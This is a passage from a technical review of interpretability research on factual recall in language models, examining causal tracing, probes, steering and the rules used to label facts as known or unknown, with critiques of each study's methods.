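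Saynova and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict a prompt's group from its tracing results at three tokens. Its accuracy was 72 or 73 percent for GPT-2 XL (the paper's text and appendix differ), 78 percent for Llama 2 7B and 74 percent for Llama 2 13B. Random guessing would give 25 percent. For GPT-2 XL, accuracy was highest on generic text, at 91 percent, lowest on guesswork, at 55 percent, and 67 percent over the three groups that involve facts.

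The network's test results may also have benefited from facts that appeared in both the training and test data. It was trained and tested on 1,000 exact-recall prompts, but GPT-2 XL's exact-recall group contains only 191 facts, each in several wordings. Unless the split kept all wordings of a fact together, the network was often tested on facts from its training data. The repetition also affects the tracing averages. If different wordings of a fact gave identical traces, the 1,000 prompts would provide no more information than 191, and the confidence intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide.

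### What else differs between the groups

Saynova and colleagues show that results differ between the four groups, but it is less clear that recall is the cause, because the groups also differ in their subjects, the correctness of their answers and probably their mix of relations.

The use of invented names is the most serious problem. A model can't have stored where Serok Nuvrome is a citizen, so it would be surprising if MLPs at his name retrieved the answer. The heuristics group is therefore a good example of prediction without recall. But the 510 CounterFact prompts with clues are about real subjects, so a model might recall the fact, use the clue, or do both. The peak could be missing for invented names but present for these prompts. Tracing the 510 prompts separately from the 478 without clues would test this more directly.

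Invented names may also carry associations for a model. Saynova and colleagues removed names that exactly matched a Wikidata entry, but GPT-2 XL still associated the invented name Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Newer models may make such associations more often. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna answered that they recognised a specific person for 14 to 20 percent of synthetic names. These figures come from the models' answers rather than measurements of their hidden states, but they suggest that invented names are an imperfect control.

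Popularity confounds the comparison between exact recall and guesswork, because the exact-recall group consists entirely of popular subjects and the guesswork group has none. The middle-layer peak could therefore come from retrieving something else about a familiar subject, rather than the fact being tested. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) makes this more plausible, since it concludes that some wrong answers arise from the same recall process as correct ones. Comparing different facts about the same popular people would help separate the two explanations.

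The types of prompt also differ in correctness. Exact-recall answers are all correct by definition, invented subjects have no correct answer, and guesswork includes errors such as "Russia" for Sonar Kollektiv, which is from Berlin. Meng and colleagues' filter would have rejected that prompt. The 67 percent mixture therefore shows that an average can hide large differences between prompts, but it doesn't reproduce the set of prompts Meng and colleagues traced. Saynova and colleagues say they don't take it as proof that the earlier results came from a mixture.

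Traces also vary with output probability within the groups, so "exact recall" is not a uniform category. When Saynova and colleagues repeated the analysis with their lowest-probability prompts, the last token of the prompt had larger effects than in the main results. They conclude that their confidence test may need improvement, or that models behave differently when the probability is low.

The checks for clues also miss some cases. For GPT-2 XL, 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects had no detected clue, compared with 8,352 that had exactly one. Since the model couldn't have memorised anything about these subjects, most of the 1,771 presumably relied on clues the checks missed. Undetected clues can also be present in the exact-recall group, where popularity is the only other safeguard. One example in that group is "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", which GPT-2 XL completes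 with "Japan". Shibuya-kei is a style of music named after a district of Tokyo, so the name is a strong hint, but the name check covers only people.

Despite these problems, two of the original conclusions are still well supported. The middle-layer MLP peak at the subject's last token and the flow of information from the subject to the prompt's last token are both clearest in the group most likely to involve recall. If guesses and clues had mainly produced the earlier results, these effects should have weakened after Saynova and colleagues removed those cases. The size of the early contribution from the other words is less certain. Researchers can no longer assume that a correct completion is a recalled fact, or that the average trace describes how the model handled each prompt.

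The middle-layer peak also doesn't establish where a fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether tracing effects predict how well researchers can change a fact by editing a given layer. Tracing effects explained at most three percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. Saynova and colleagues reply that tracing and editing may address different questions. This is reasonable, but it limits tracing to supporting claims about which states help produce the answer.

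### Newer models and other architectures

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023. More recent studies have repeated the tracing and knockout experiments on other models, but nobody seems to have published PrISM's four-group comparison for a model newer than Llama 2.

The broadest of these studies, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), raises doubts about the role of MLPs. It covers 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Choe and colleagues traced 100 CounterFact prompts that the models had completed correctly, without separating recall from guesses. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the early MLPs had the largest effects at the subject's last token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had large effects too, and they conclude that these models rely on attention more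 than on MLPs.

Their evidence for that ranking is mixed. When they disabled the most important attention layers during tracing, the effect fell by only 8 percent for Qwen and didn't fall at all for the DeepSeek model. Disabling the most important MLP layers cut it by 84 percent in both. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a disabled attention layer, so they also tried cancelling all attention updates over five neighbouring layers at the subject's last token. In early layers, this greatly reduced the number of subject-related words in the model's top 50 tokens, but the experiment didn't measure the probability of the requested answer. There are also exceptions within the families. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed the attention pattern in this last experiment, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Early attention probably matters in some models,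 but these results don't seem to show that it replaces the MLPs.

Selection could contribute to such differences. If researchers use each model's own correct completions, they trace the models on different facts, and one set may contain more guesses than another. The mix would also vary by chance in samples of 100. If 40 percent of the eligible prompts were exact recall, the share in a random sample would often fall anywhere between 30 and 50 percent. It isn't obvious that a different mix would move the effect from MLPs to attention, but researchers can't rule that out from averages alone.

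Other studies agree more closely with the earlier findings. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used a faster approximation of tracing and found the same two important sites in every language model it tested: early layers at the subject, and middle-to-late layers at the last token. In these models, both attention and MLPs mattered at the subject. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) ran attention knockout on prompts in English and other languages, and located the transfer of both subject and relation information in layers 10 to 20. It marked the relation words by hand, which tests whether the relation itself matters better than Geva and colleagues' method of counting every word outside the subject as part of the relation.

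Similar results also hold for models other than standard transformers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted the knockout method to Mamba, which passes information between tokens through a running state. Blocking information from the subject in later-middle layers again notably lowered the answer's probability. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the early MLPs recovered 0.917 of the effect, compared with 0.967 for the MLPs in all layers and 0.207 for the late MLPs alone.

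These replications make it unlikely that the main pattern is specific to GPT-2. They don't show how much of it comes from recall, because a mixed set of prompts could produce the same average in each model.

Newer filters can remove some unsuitable prompts. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies models that send each token through only a few of many specialised MLPs. It measures how strongly a model prefers the true object a_t to a false one a_f, using their scores before the model converts them into probabilities:

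Δ = score(a_t) − score(a_f)

The paper keeps a fact only if both objects are single tokens and the clean and noised runs give sufficient margins. Requiring that noise on the subject weaken the preference would remove prompts like the one about religion, where the answer doesn't depend on the subject. But it wouldn't remove prompts where the subject's name contains a clue to the answer, because the noise destroys the clue too. The paper's example is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the true object and "Milan" as the false one. A model could complete that prompt correctly by copying the first word.

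## Effects on comparisons of right and wrong answers

Wrong answers, like right ones, can be of more than one kind. In an example from *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the national animal of Greenland. It gave the reference answer, "Polar bear", when the prompt included three solved examples. With one solved example and an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", its greedy answer was "Arctic fox". A researcher who used only the second prompt would label the fact unknown and group it with facts the model never gets right. A comparison of hidden states for right and wrong answers would then average over two kinds of error that may arise in different ways.

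### Separating error from ignorance

In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (April 2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues introduced a two-stage rule for separating errors despite knowledge from errors due to ignorance. They first ask each question several times with an ordinary prompt to see whether the model knows the answer. If the model never gets a question right, its wrong answers to that question are errors due to ignorance. They then ask the known questions again with a prompt that may lead the model astray, and any wrong answers are errors despite knowledge.

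*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error* tightened the rule in October 2024, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reused it in February 2025. In October 2025, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues) combined the rule with a measure of certainty.

| Version | Answers per question | Known | Unknown | Prompts in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Five sampled | 4 or 5 right | None right | Three false solved examples |
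| October 2024 | One greedy, five sampled at temperature 0.5 | All 6 right | None right | Truthful instruction, persona, Alice and Bob, three false solved examples |
| February 2025 | One greedy, five sampled at temperature 0.5 | All 6 right | Not used | Child with a school project, Alice and Bob |
| October 2025 | One greedy, five sampled at temperature 0.5 | All 6 right | None right | Truthful instruction, persona, Alice and Bob, realistic requests |

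All four versions leave out the facts in between.

The April 2024 version used trivia questions and two models, Llama-2-7B and Goat-7B. One of its false examples gave helium as the element with the symbol H. The prompt also had "wrong answer" where the ordinary prompt has "answer", even after the test question. Simhi and colleagues then measured how this changed the rank of the right answer among all the tokens the model could produce:

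s = rank(right answer, after false examples) − rank(right answer, after true examples)

They labelled a question a hallucination if s was at least 1 and the model had answered correctly after the true examples. But a model that completes "wrong answer:" with a wrong answer is only following the prompt, so this version gives weak evidence about failures of recall.

The later versions test three base models (Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on two question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The first stage uses three solved examples and limits answers to five tokens. The matching rule is called exact match, but it accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, such as "A bird" for "Bird". *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives the limit as five tokens in one place and ten in another, while *HACK* uses five in its knowledge experiments and ten in its certainty experiments.

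The personas, the truthful instruction and the Alice and Bob prompt were milder but still led to errors on 4 to 14 percent of known questions, compared with 11 to 24 percent for the false examples. The Alice and Bob prompt contains spelling mistakes and describes a test that Bob can pass by getting only half the answers right. *HACK* also replaced the false examples with ordinary requests such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?", which led to errors on 4 to 11 percent.

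It isn't clear how much the added text contributed to these errors, because the first stage uses three solved examples and the milder prompts use only one. Llama might have answered "Arctic fox" after a single example even without any instruction to be truthful. A prompt with one example and no added text would separate the two effects.

Some of the answers labelled as errors may also be correct answers in different words. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 by hand and found one such case, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 13 percent. For the experiments on certainty, which include instruction-tuned models, they added filters for synonyms, similar spellings and shared word stems. These filters removed 10 to 45 percent of the errors, but they were deliberately strict, so many of the discarded answers may really have been wrong.

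### How stable the known group is

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error* compared eight settings of the first stage on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, changing the temperature, the number of samples, the token limit or the solved examples one at a time. On average, two settings gave the same label for 92 to 94 percent of questions, depending on the model. Agreement was lowest, at about 80 percent, when one of the two settings had no solved examples. Seven of the 28 pairs include that setting, so the other pairs must have agreed on roughly 96 to 98 percent of questions. The label is therefore stable across similar prompts, but removing the solved examples changes it for about one question in five.

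In *HACK*, only 3 to 5 percent of questions got a mix of right and wrong answers, whereas SliCK put 42 percent of PaLM 2-S's training facts in its two middle grades. The models and questions differ, but so do the rules. *HACK* uses six answers to one prompt, so it can miss failures on other prompts, while SliCK uses ten prompts. If those ten included the one that produced "Arctic fox", the polar bear fact would be MaybeKnown instead of HighlyKnown. The strict rule of Calderon and colleagues requires success on every question, so a similar failure would make a fact unknown. The label "error despite knowledge" therefore partly marks facts that the model recalls less reliably.

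### What probes can separate

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error* trained linear probes to classify answers as right, wrong despite knowledge, or wrong from ignorance, with up to 1,000 examples of each. The probes used the hidden state at the answer's last token. On TriviaQA, accuracy at the highest layer was 60 to 70 percent when the prompt contained false examples and around 50 percent with the milder prompts, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

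These figures don't show which groups the probes could tell apart. Suppose a probe always recognises an error from ignorance but guesses between the other two groups. Its accuracy would be

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 67 percent

A probe that separated right from wrong perfectly but couldn't distinguish the two kinds of error would also score 67 percent. The more direct test used only the two kinds of error. Accuracy was sometimes close to 80 percent with the false examples, and above chance with the other prompts. The hidden states therefore differ somewhat between the two groups, but the groups also contain different questions, so the probe may have detected familiarity with the subjects.

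Comparing right answers with errors despite knowledge avoids much of this problem, because both groups passed the same first stage. Probes trained on answers given after false examples also worked on answers to the Alice and Bob prompt. At layer 15, they were on average 5 points less accurate than probes trained on the Alice and Bob answers. *HACK* reports a loss of less than 5 points when probes trained on one of its prompts are tested on another.

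The probes transfer between prompts even though the prompts often cause errors on different questions. In *HACK*, the overlap between the errors from two prompts was 0.29 to 0.47 for the same model. The probes must therefore use something more general than the wording of one prompt, but it may still be a property of the questions, such as their difficulty. A strict test would exclude from the training data every question that appears in the test data, even with a different prompt.

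The labels also need to come from the model's own answers. Many studies pair each question with a right answer and an invented wrong one, then train a probe to distinguish them. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error* found that these probes were worse at detecting errors the model makes despite knowing the answer than probes trained on the model's own errors. The probes trained on invented answers did no better than chance at predicting an error from the question alone. Each question in their training data appears with both a right and a wrong answer, so the hidden states before the answer are identical and the probe can't learn to predict an error from them.

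### Steering one kind of error

Steering changes a model's hidden states while it is answering. Simhi and colleagues used it in *HACK* to test their labels. They averaged the states for right answers (F) and for errors (H), and added the difference to the state E of a new question:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here α sets the strength of the intervention and was 5 in the main experiments. The intervention changed the outputs of the 48 attention heads (separate units within attention layers) that best distinguished right from wrong answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became correct, with the range over four prompts.

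| Model | Questions | Errors despite knowledge | Errors from ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 18–21% | 5–7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 13–17% | 5–7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | TriviaQA | 14–19% | 6–7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 7–13% | 4–7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 11–19% | 2–5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Natural Questions | 13–23% | 4–6% |

Steering corrected more errors despite knowledge than errors from ignorance in every case, while 93 to 99 percent of right answers stayed right. In a preliminary test on Llama, steering the MLPs corrected 32 percent of errors despite knowledge and 2 percent of errors from ignorance, but only about 85 percent of right answers stayed right. The difference between the two kinds of error therefore doesn't depend on steering attention heads.

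Simhi and colleagues argue that steering can succeed only if the model already has the knowledge. This is reasonable, because steering adds the same vector for every question, so the vector can't contain a specific answer such as "Polar bear". Apart from lucky guesses, an answer that becomes correct after steering must come from the model's parameters.

But part of the difference follows from how they chose the groups. A fact enters the known group only if the model gets it right six times out of six with another prompt, so when the model makes an error, the right answer is probably not far behind. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.30 and the leading wrong one 0.45. If steering doubles the ratio of the first to the second, the right answer moves ahead. If the right answer had started at 0.01, as it might for an unknown fact, the same doubling would not change the greedy answer.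 Steering would then succeed on one group and fail on the other even if the model processed both kinds of error in the same way.

Changing the prompt gives a useful baseline for steering. If two prompts cause equal numbers of errors, with an overlap of 0.29 to 0.47, then 36 to 55 percent of the errors from one prompt don't occur with the other. Switching prompts would therefore correct more errors despite knowledge than steering did. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error* found a similar contrast when it added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9 to 51 percent of errors despite knowledge and 1 to 3 percent of errors from ignorance. These results confirm that errors despite knowledge are easier to reverse than errors from ignorance, but the labels already made that likely.

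*HACK* also used a different vector for each group. For errors despite knowledge, the vector was the difference between right and wrong answers to known questions. For errors from ignorance, it was the difference between right answers to known questions and wrong answers to unknown ones, and this difference may mostly reflect subject matter or familiarity. Adding the same vector to both groups would be a fairer test, especially if the researchers matched the two groups' errors on the probability of the right answer. Adding a random vector of the same size would show how many errors any disturbance corrects.

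Failure to steer a model to the correct answer is much weaker evidence than success. On TriviaQA, about four in five errors despite knowledge stayed wrong after steering, although the model had answered all those questions correctly six times. So failed steering can't establish that the model lacks the facts in the other group. *HACK* notes, citing *Inside-Out*, that a model may encode a fact but consistently fail to generate it.

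### Adding certainty

*HACK* also divides errors by how certain the model is, which gives four types.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Unknown fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The experiments on certainty focus on known facts. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the certainty threshold that minimized the combined number of wrong answers classed as certain and right answers classed as uncertain.

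Between 9 and 43 percent of the errors models made on questions they knew counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. This rule will almost inevitably count some errors as certain, because no threshold can perfectly separate right from wrong answers if their certainty scores overlap. Certain errors are also a small share of all answers. For Mistral on Natural Questions, about 9 percent of known questions produced errors with realistic prompts, and about 40 percent of such errors counted as certain by token probability. These figures suggest that Mistral made certain errors on roughly 4 percent of the known questions.

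The certain errors were more consistent across prompts than other errors. On Natural Questions, the certain errors under two prompts overlapped by 26 to 41 percent when the researchers measured certainty by token probability, compared with 5 to 14 percent for random groups of errors of the same size. This is good evidence that the certain errors aren't random noise, but it doesn't show that they have a separate cause. The overlap would also be high if a model's certainty about its answer to a question changed little between prompts.

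The same probability threshold can mean different things for different models. In one test in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, about 20 percent of the Mistral base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20 percent of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, many more of the tuned model's errors would therefore count as certain, although part of the difference may only reflect how instruction tuning changes probabilities.

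### Errors that depend on the subject

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* divides wrong answers by whether they depend on the subject, regardless of whether another prompt would produce the right answer. If a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, it may be using a strong association between Obama and the city. If it gives Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, it may just be naming a plausible city.

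The researchers took 12,293 facts from Wikidata and asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 to complete a sentence about each one. For every wrong greedy answer, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the original distribution P with the distribution Q after blocking:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

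Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is computed from KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, so it is zero if blocking changes nothing. An error counts as associated if its JS divergence is above the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
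| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors looked much like right answers inside the model. Disturbing the subject's hidden states, the attention from the subject, or the last token's hidden states had similar effects on both, and much less effect on unassociated errors. In Llama, the subject's hidden states also had about the same norm for associated errors as for right answers, but their norm was about 5 percent smaller for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15.

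Existing methods for detecting wrong answers worked much better on unassociated errors than on associated ones. For Llama, their AUROC was 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. After being trained to refuse, the model also refused more often for unassociated errors (82 percent) than for associated ones (33 percent).

Pooling all the errors would hide this difference. About 16 percent of Llama's errors were associated. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.58 on those and 0.90 on the rest, its overall AUROC would be 0.16 × 0.58 + 0.84 × 0.90, or about 0.85. The detector would do little better than chance on the associated errors, but its overall score would look like good evidence that hidden states distinguish right from wrong answers.

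The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect recall, not truth. The detection results support this, but some of the other similarities between right answers and associated errors follow from the labels. Associated errors must, by definition, depend on the subject more than the average right answer does, so blocking attention to the subject is guaranteed to affect them strongly, as the paper acknowledges. The subject's states can influence the last token only through attention, so an answer that changes when the researchers block this attention will usually also change when they disturb the states. The paper nevertheless treats the effect of disturbing the states as independent confirmation.

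The split may also partly reflect confidence. Suppose a model gives 20 cities a probability of 5 percent each when the subject is blocked. The divergence is large if the model originally gave Chicago 90 percent, but small if it gave Portland 10 percent and spread the rest evenly over the other cities. Matching right and wrong answers on their original probabilities would show how much of the resemblance comes from confidence. Applying the same cut to the right answers would also help, because they include guesses that don't depend much on the subject.

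### A known person with an unknown birthplace

Some labels apply to an entity, such as a person or a film, instead of a single fact. Li and Shi count an entity as known if the model gives one specific, correct fact about it. A researcher could instead require two facts, or most of a list. Unless the rule requires every fact, a model can count as knowing an entity without knowing a particular fact about it.

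Suppose a model correctly gives a footballer's club, position and nationality but not his birthplace. The player counts as a known entity even though his birthplace is an unknown fact. Conversely, a model might correctly give an obscure politician's birthplace but not her party, school or spouse, and a researcher who tests only those three facts would label her unknown.

A direction in the hidden states that responds to familiar names may show that the model has stored something about the entity, but it can't by itself show that the model has stored the entity's birthplace. If adding this direction makes the model answer or refuse more often, recognition affects whether the model attempts an answer, but the answer could still be wrong.

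*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* breaks down Llama's answers by the popularity of the subject. For the most popular subjects, 52 percent of answers were right, 14 percent were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated errors. For the least popular, the figures were 5, 1 and 94 percent. Popularity isn't the same as recognition, but Llama probably recognises most of the popular subjects, and it still got nearly half of those facts wrong.

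A recognition signal can still appear to predict whether individual answers are right. For example, suppose a probe detects only whether a subject belongs to the most or least popular group, and is tested on equal numbers of facts from each. The popular group contains 91 percent of the right answers and 34 percent of the wrong ones, so the probe's AUROC would be (1 + 0.91 − 0.34)/2, or 0.79, even though it couldn't distinguish the facts the model knows about a given person from those it doesn't. Researchers can test whether a probe makes that distinction by comparing right and wrong answers about the same person, with the relations balanced.

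### Models trained on unknown facts

When researchers test a model on real facts, they have to infer what it knows from its answers. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided much of this problem by inventing people and controlling which facts about them the model learned. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. The researchers further pre-trained the model on some of these facts, which counted as known, and held back others as unknown. The test facts appeared in this pre-training but not in the later fine-tuning.

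Dang and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They fine-tuned it on known facts of all four types, then repeated the training with unknown facts for one type. On average, this cut accuracy on known test facts of the same type by more than half. Accuracy fell by about 1 percent on other types and about 9 percent on real questions from EntityQuestions. The model therefore started making errors on facts it knew before fine-tuning.

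Fine-tuning could have erased those facts, but this is less likely because adding a small number of known facts late in training greatly reduced the errors, even though the test facts weren't among them. Training on different facts shouldn't restore ones the model had lost. This is stronger evidence that the model erred despite knowing the answer than success with another prompt would be, since the researchers controlled both the original learning and the later training.

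The attention analysis suggests how the errors arise. After training on unknown facts, the model attended less to the key entity in the question and more to the surrounding words. Errors also spread more to questions with similar wording. Adding known facts late in training restored much of the attention to the entity. Attention weights don't by themselves show what caused an answer, so blocking attention to the person's name before and after adding the known facts would be a useful test.

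These errors seem to differ from the associated errors about people like Obama. Both can occur when a model knows the right answer, but an associated error depends strongly on the subject, while the fine-tuned Qwen model attended too little to the subject. The model knew the facts, but its wrong answers would still count as unassociated errors if they changed little when researchers blocked the subject. An unassociated error therefore does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact.

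A model that makes an associated error doesn't necessarily know the right answer. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may answer "Honolulu" to another prompt, or it may never produce "Honolulu" at all. The error depends on the subject in both cases, but only the first case would pass the six-answer test.

This may explain why probes found some signal for errors despite knowledge while detectors performed poorly on associated errors. The models are unlikely to be the main reason, because both lines of work used Mistral-7B-v0.3 and closely related 8-billion-parameter Llama models. But one used trivia questions and altered the prompts to provoke errors, while the other used Wikidata sentences and errors that occurred without altered prompts. The detectors' training data may matter too. When Simhi and colleagues increased the share of certain errors in a probe's training data to 65 percent,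 the probe outperformed existing methods on those errors by 1 to 5 percent. Applying both ways of splitting errors to the same answers, with the same probe, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the labels.

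## Testing a rule and checking that a finding survives another one

Dang and colleagues knew which facts their Qwen model had learned because they had invented the people and taught the model about them. Researchers can test a labelling rule similarly, by applying it to a model whose training facts they recorded. For other models, they have to rely on less direct evidence, such as whether SliCK's grades predict answers after fine-tuning, or whether steering corrects one kind of error more often than another. None of these tests gives a complete list of what a model knows, so researchers also need to check that a mechanistic finding holds under more than one rule.

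### Training on recorded facts

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on a database of facts instead of ordinary text. Each fact was a short string with a subject, a relation and an object, and appeared once per pass through the data. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers split the facts by subject, so a model saw either all of the dataset's facts about a subject, such as an album, or none of them. They counted an answer as wrong if it matched none of the objects listed for that subject and relation.

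The smallest training set had about 6.5 million facts. After up to 200 passes through it, the largest model still answered wrongly about 5 percent of the time at temperature 1 and about 1.5 percent at temperature 0. Models of every size needed at least 20 passes to get close to the lowest error rate for their size. The best models were right about half the time on facts they had never seen, presumably because many objects are easy to guess from the relation or the subject's name. Exposure to a fact is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct answer.

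*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and a major. The researchers wrote 25 sentence templates per attribute and split them differently for each person, with 20 for training and five for testing, so a model that completes a test sentence correctly can't be repeating one it has memorised.

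They also calculated the lowest loss a model could reach if it knew how common each attribute value is but nothing about individuals. This loss, the average of −ln(probability of the correct value), equals the entropy of the values. For 100 equally common majors, it is ln 100, or about 4.6. A lower loss means that the model has learned something about particular people.

The main model, with 44 million parameters, quickly reached this baseline and stayed there as training on biographies continued. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. During the plateau, the model developed the attention patterns that it later used for recall. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. A model in this phase has been exposed to the facts but can't yet recall them, so a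 researcher who labelled facts by exposure would wrongly count them as known.

Neither study compares labelling rules, but models like these would make it easy to measure how often a rule accepts guesses, by applying it to people the model has never seen. If the model guesses evenly among 100 majors, its greedy answer will be right 1 percent of the time, and at least one of 50 sampled answers will be right 39 percent of the time. Researchers could also test rules that count agreement among samples. Zucchet and colleagues found that the model began to make overconfident predictions about unseen people as soon as it learned about the people in its training data, so an agreement rule might label some of those guesses as knowledge.

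False negatives are harder to measure. If a rule labels a training fact unknown, the rule may have missed the model's knowledge, or the model may never have learned the fact.

### Counting exposure in a real training corpus

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The researchers counted how often the names of people, places and other entities appear in that data, then asked the models multiple-choice questions about the most frequent entities and about those that appear exactly once. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, answered 86.5 percent of questions correctly for frequent entities and 53.6 percent for entities seen once. The largest, with 32 billion, answered 92.2 and 68.2 percent correctly.

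Random guessing would give 25 percent. The smallest model scored 53.6 percent on questions about entities seen once, so it would have known about 38 percent of the answers if it guessed at random on the rest. This estimate is rough, because a model can often rule out some of the options. Accuracy was 33 to 44 percent even on questions about events after the models' release, from which Ye and colleagues had removed every question that any of three OLMo models answered correctly in 11 open-ended attempts. The counts are also imperfect, because a search for exact names misses text that uses another name, and a name can appear without the fact.

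Ye and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the hidden states. It scored 84 percent for entities seen once, and they conclude that the 7-billion-parameter model encodes rare facts that it fails to express. But the probe detects whether an answer is correct, which is a different task from choosing among four options, and they acknowledge that the two scores aren't directly comparable. A probe could do well by detecting when the model is guessing, even if the model didn't encode the right answer. Testing whether the probe scores the right answer higher than wrong answers to the same question would give better evidence.

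### Knowledge relative to a scoring method

*Inside-Out* does this. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method S, which gives a number to each candidate answer to a question q. They pair every correct candidate a with every plausible wrong candidate b and count how often the correct one scores higher:

K(q) = number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b) / number of all pairs

The full definition averages K over all wordings of the question, but the study used only one wording because scoring so many answers would have taken a lot of compute. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every correct candidate scores higher than every wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

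They compared four scoring methods. Three are external, meaning they use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct. The fourth is internal, a probe on the model's hidden states. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B for the Volvo B58 question, leaving out the length-adjusted probability.

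| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong candidates make eight pairs. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three of the wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1. It gives even the best answer a probability below one half, but this doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

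The probe had a higher average K than every external method for all three models and all four relations. The best external method was always P(True), and the probe's K was 40 percent higher than that on average, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent higher for Gemma. These differences are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would be 40 percent.

The probe also ranked the reference answer first for some questions that the models got wrong in all 1,000 samples. In 7.2 percent of all questions, it ranked that answer first even though the model gave it a probability below 0.01. This is unlikely to be chance, because each question about a spouse had roughly 200 different candidates by the paper's counts, and a random order would put the reference answer first less than 1 percent of the time.

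### What a trained probe might add

The probe is trained on 2,000 labelled questions, whereas the external methods use no training. The probe might learn facts from those questions, or learn which answers are often correct. Some of the "hidden knowledge" would then come from the probe's training rather than from the language model.

As precautions, Gekhman and colleagues used a simple linear probe and removed test questions from its training data. For relations such as marriage, where subject and object are both people, they also made sure that a subject in one set didn't appear as an object in the other. Training the probe on half as much data gave almost the same performance. The answers for the four relations are hard to guess. The probe's advantage also appears for spouses. Learning common answers might help with record labels, but it can't explain the result for spouses, because one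 person is rarely the right answer to two questions.

A probe trained on right answers to known questions and wrong answers to unknown ones may only detect whether the model knows the answer to the question. To avoid this, they also limited training to questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at temperature 2. The probe might still learn to prefer probable answers, since the right answer in each pair was the greedy one. But that wouldn't explain why it gave the top rank to reference answers whose probability was below 0.01.

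How the names are written might explain some of those cases. The correct training answers all matched a reference answer exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. A probe could therefore learn to score names higher when they look like dataset entries, as the reference answer added to the candidates does. A useful control would add a wrong name from the same dataset, such as another person's spouse, and check how often the probe ranks it first. A probe trained on the three external scores together would also be a fairer comparison than each score alone.

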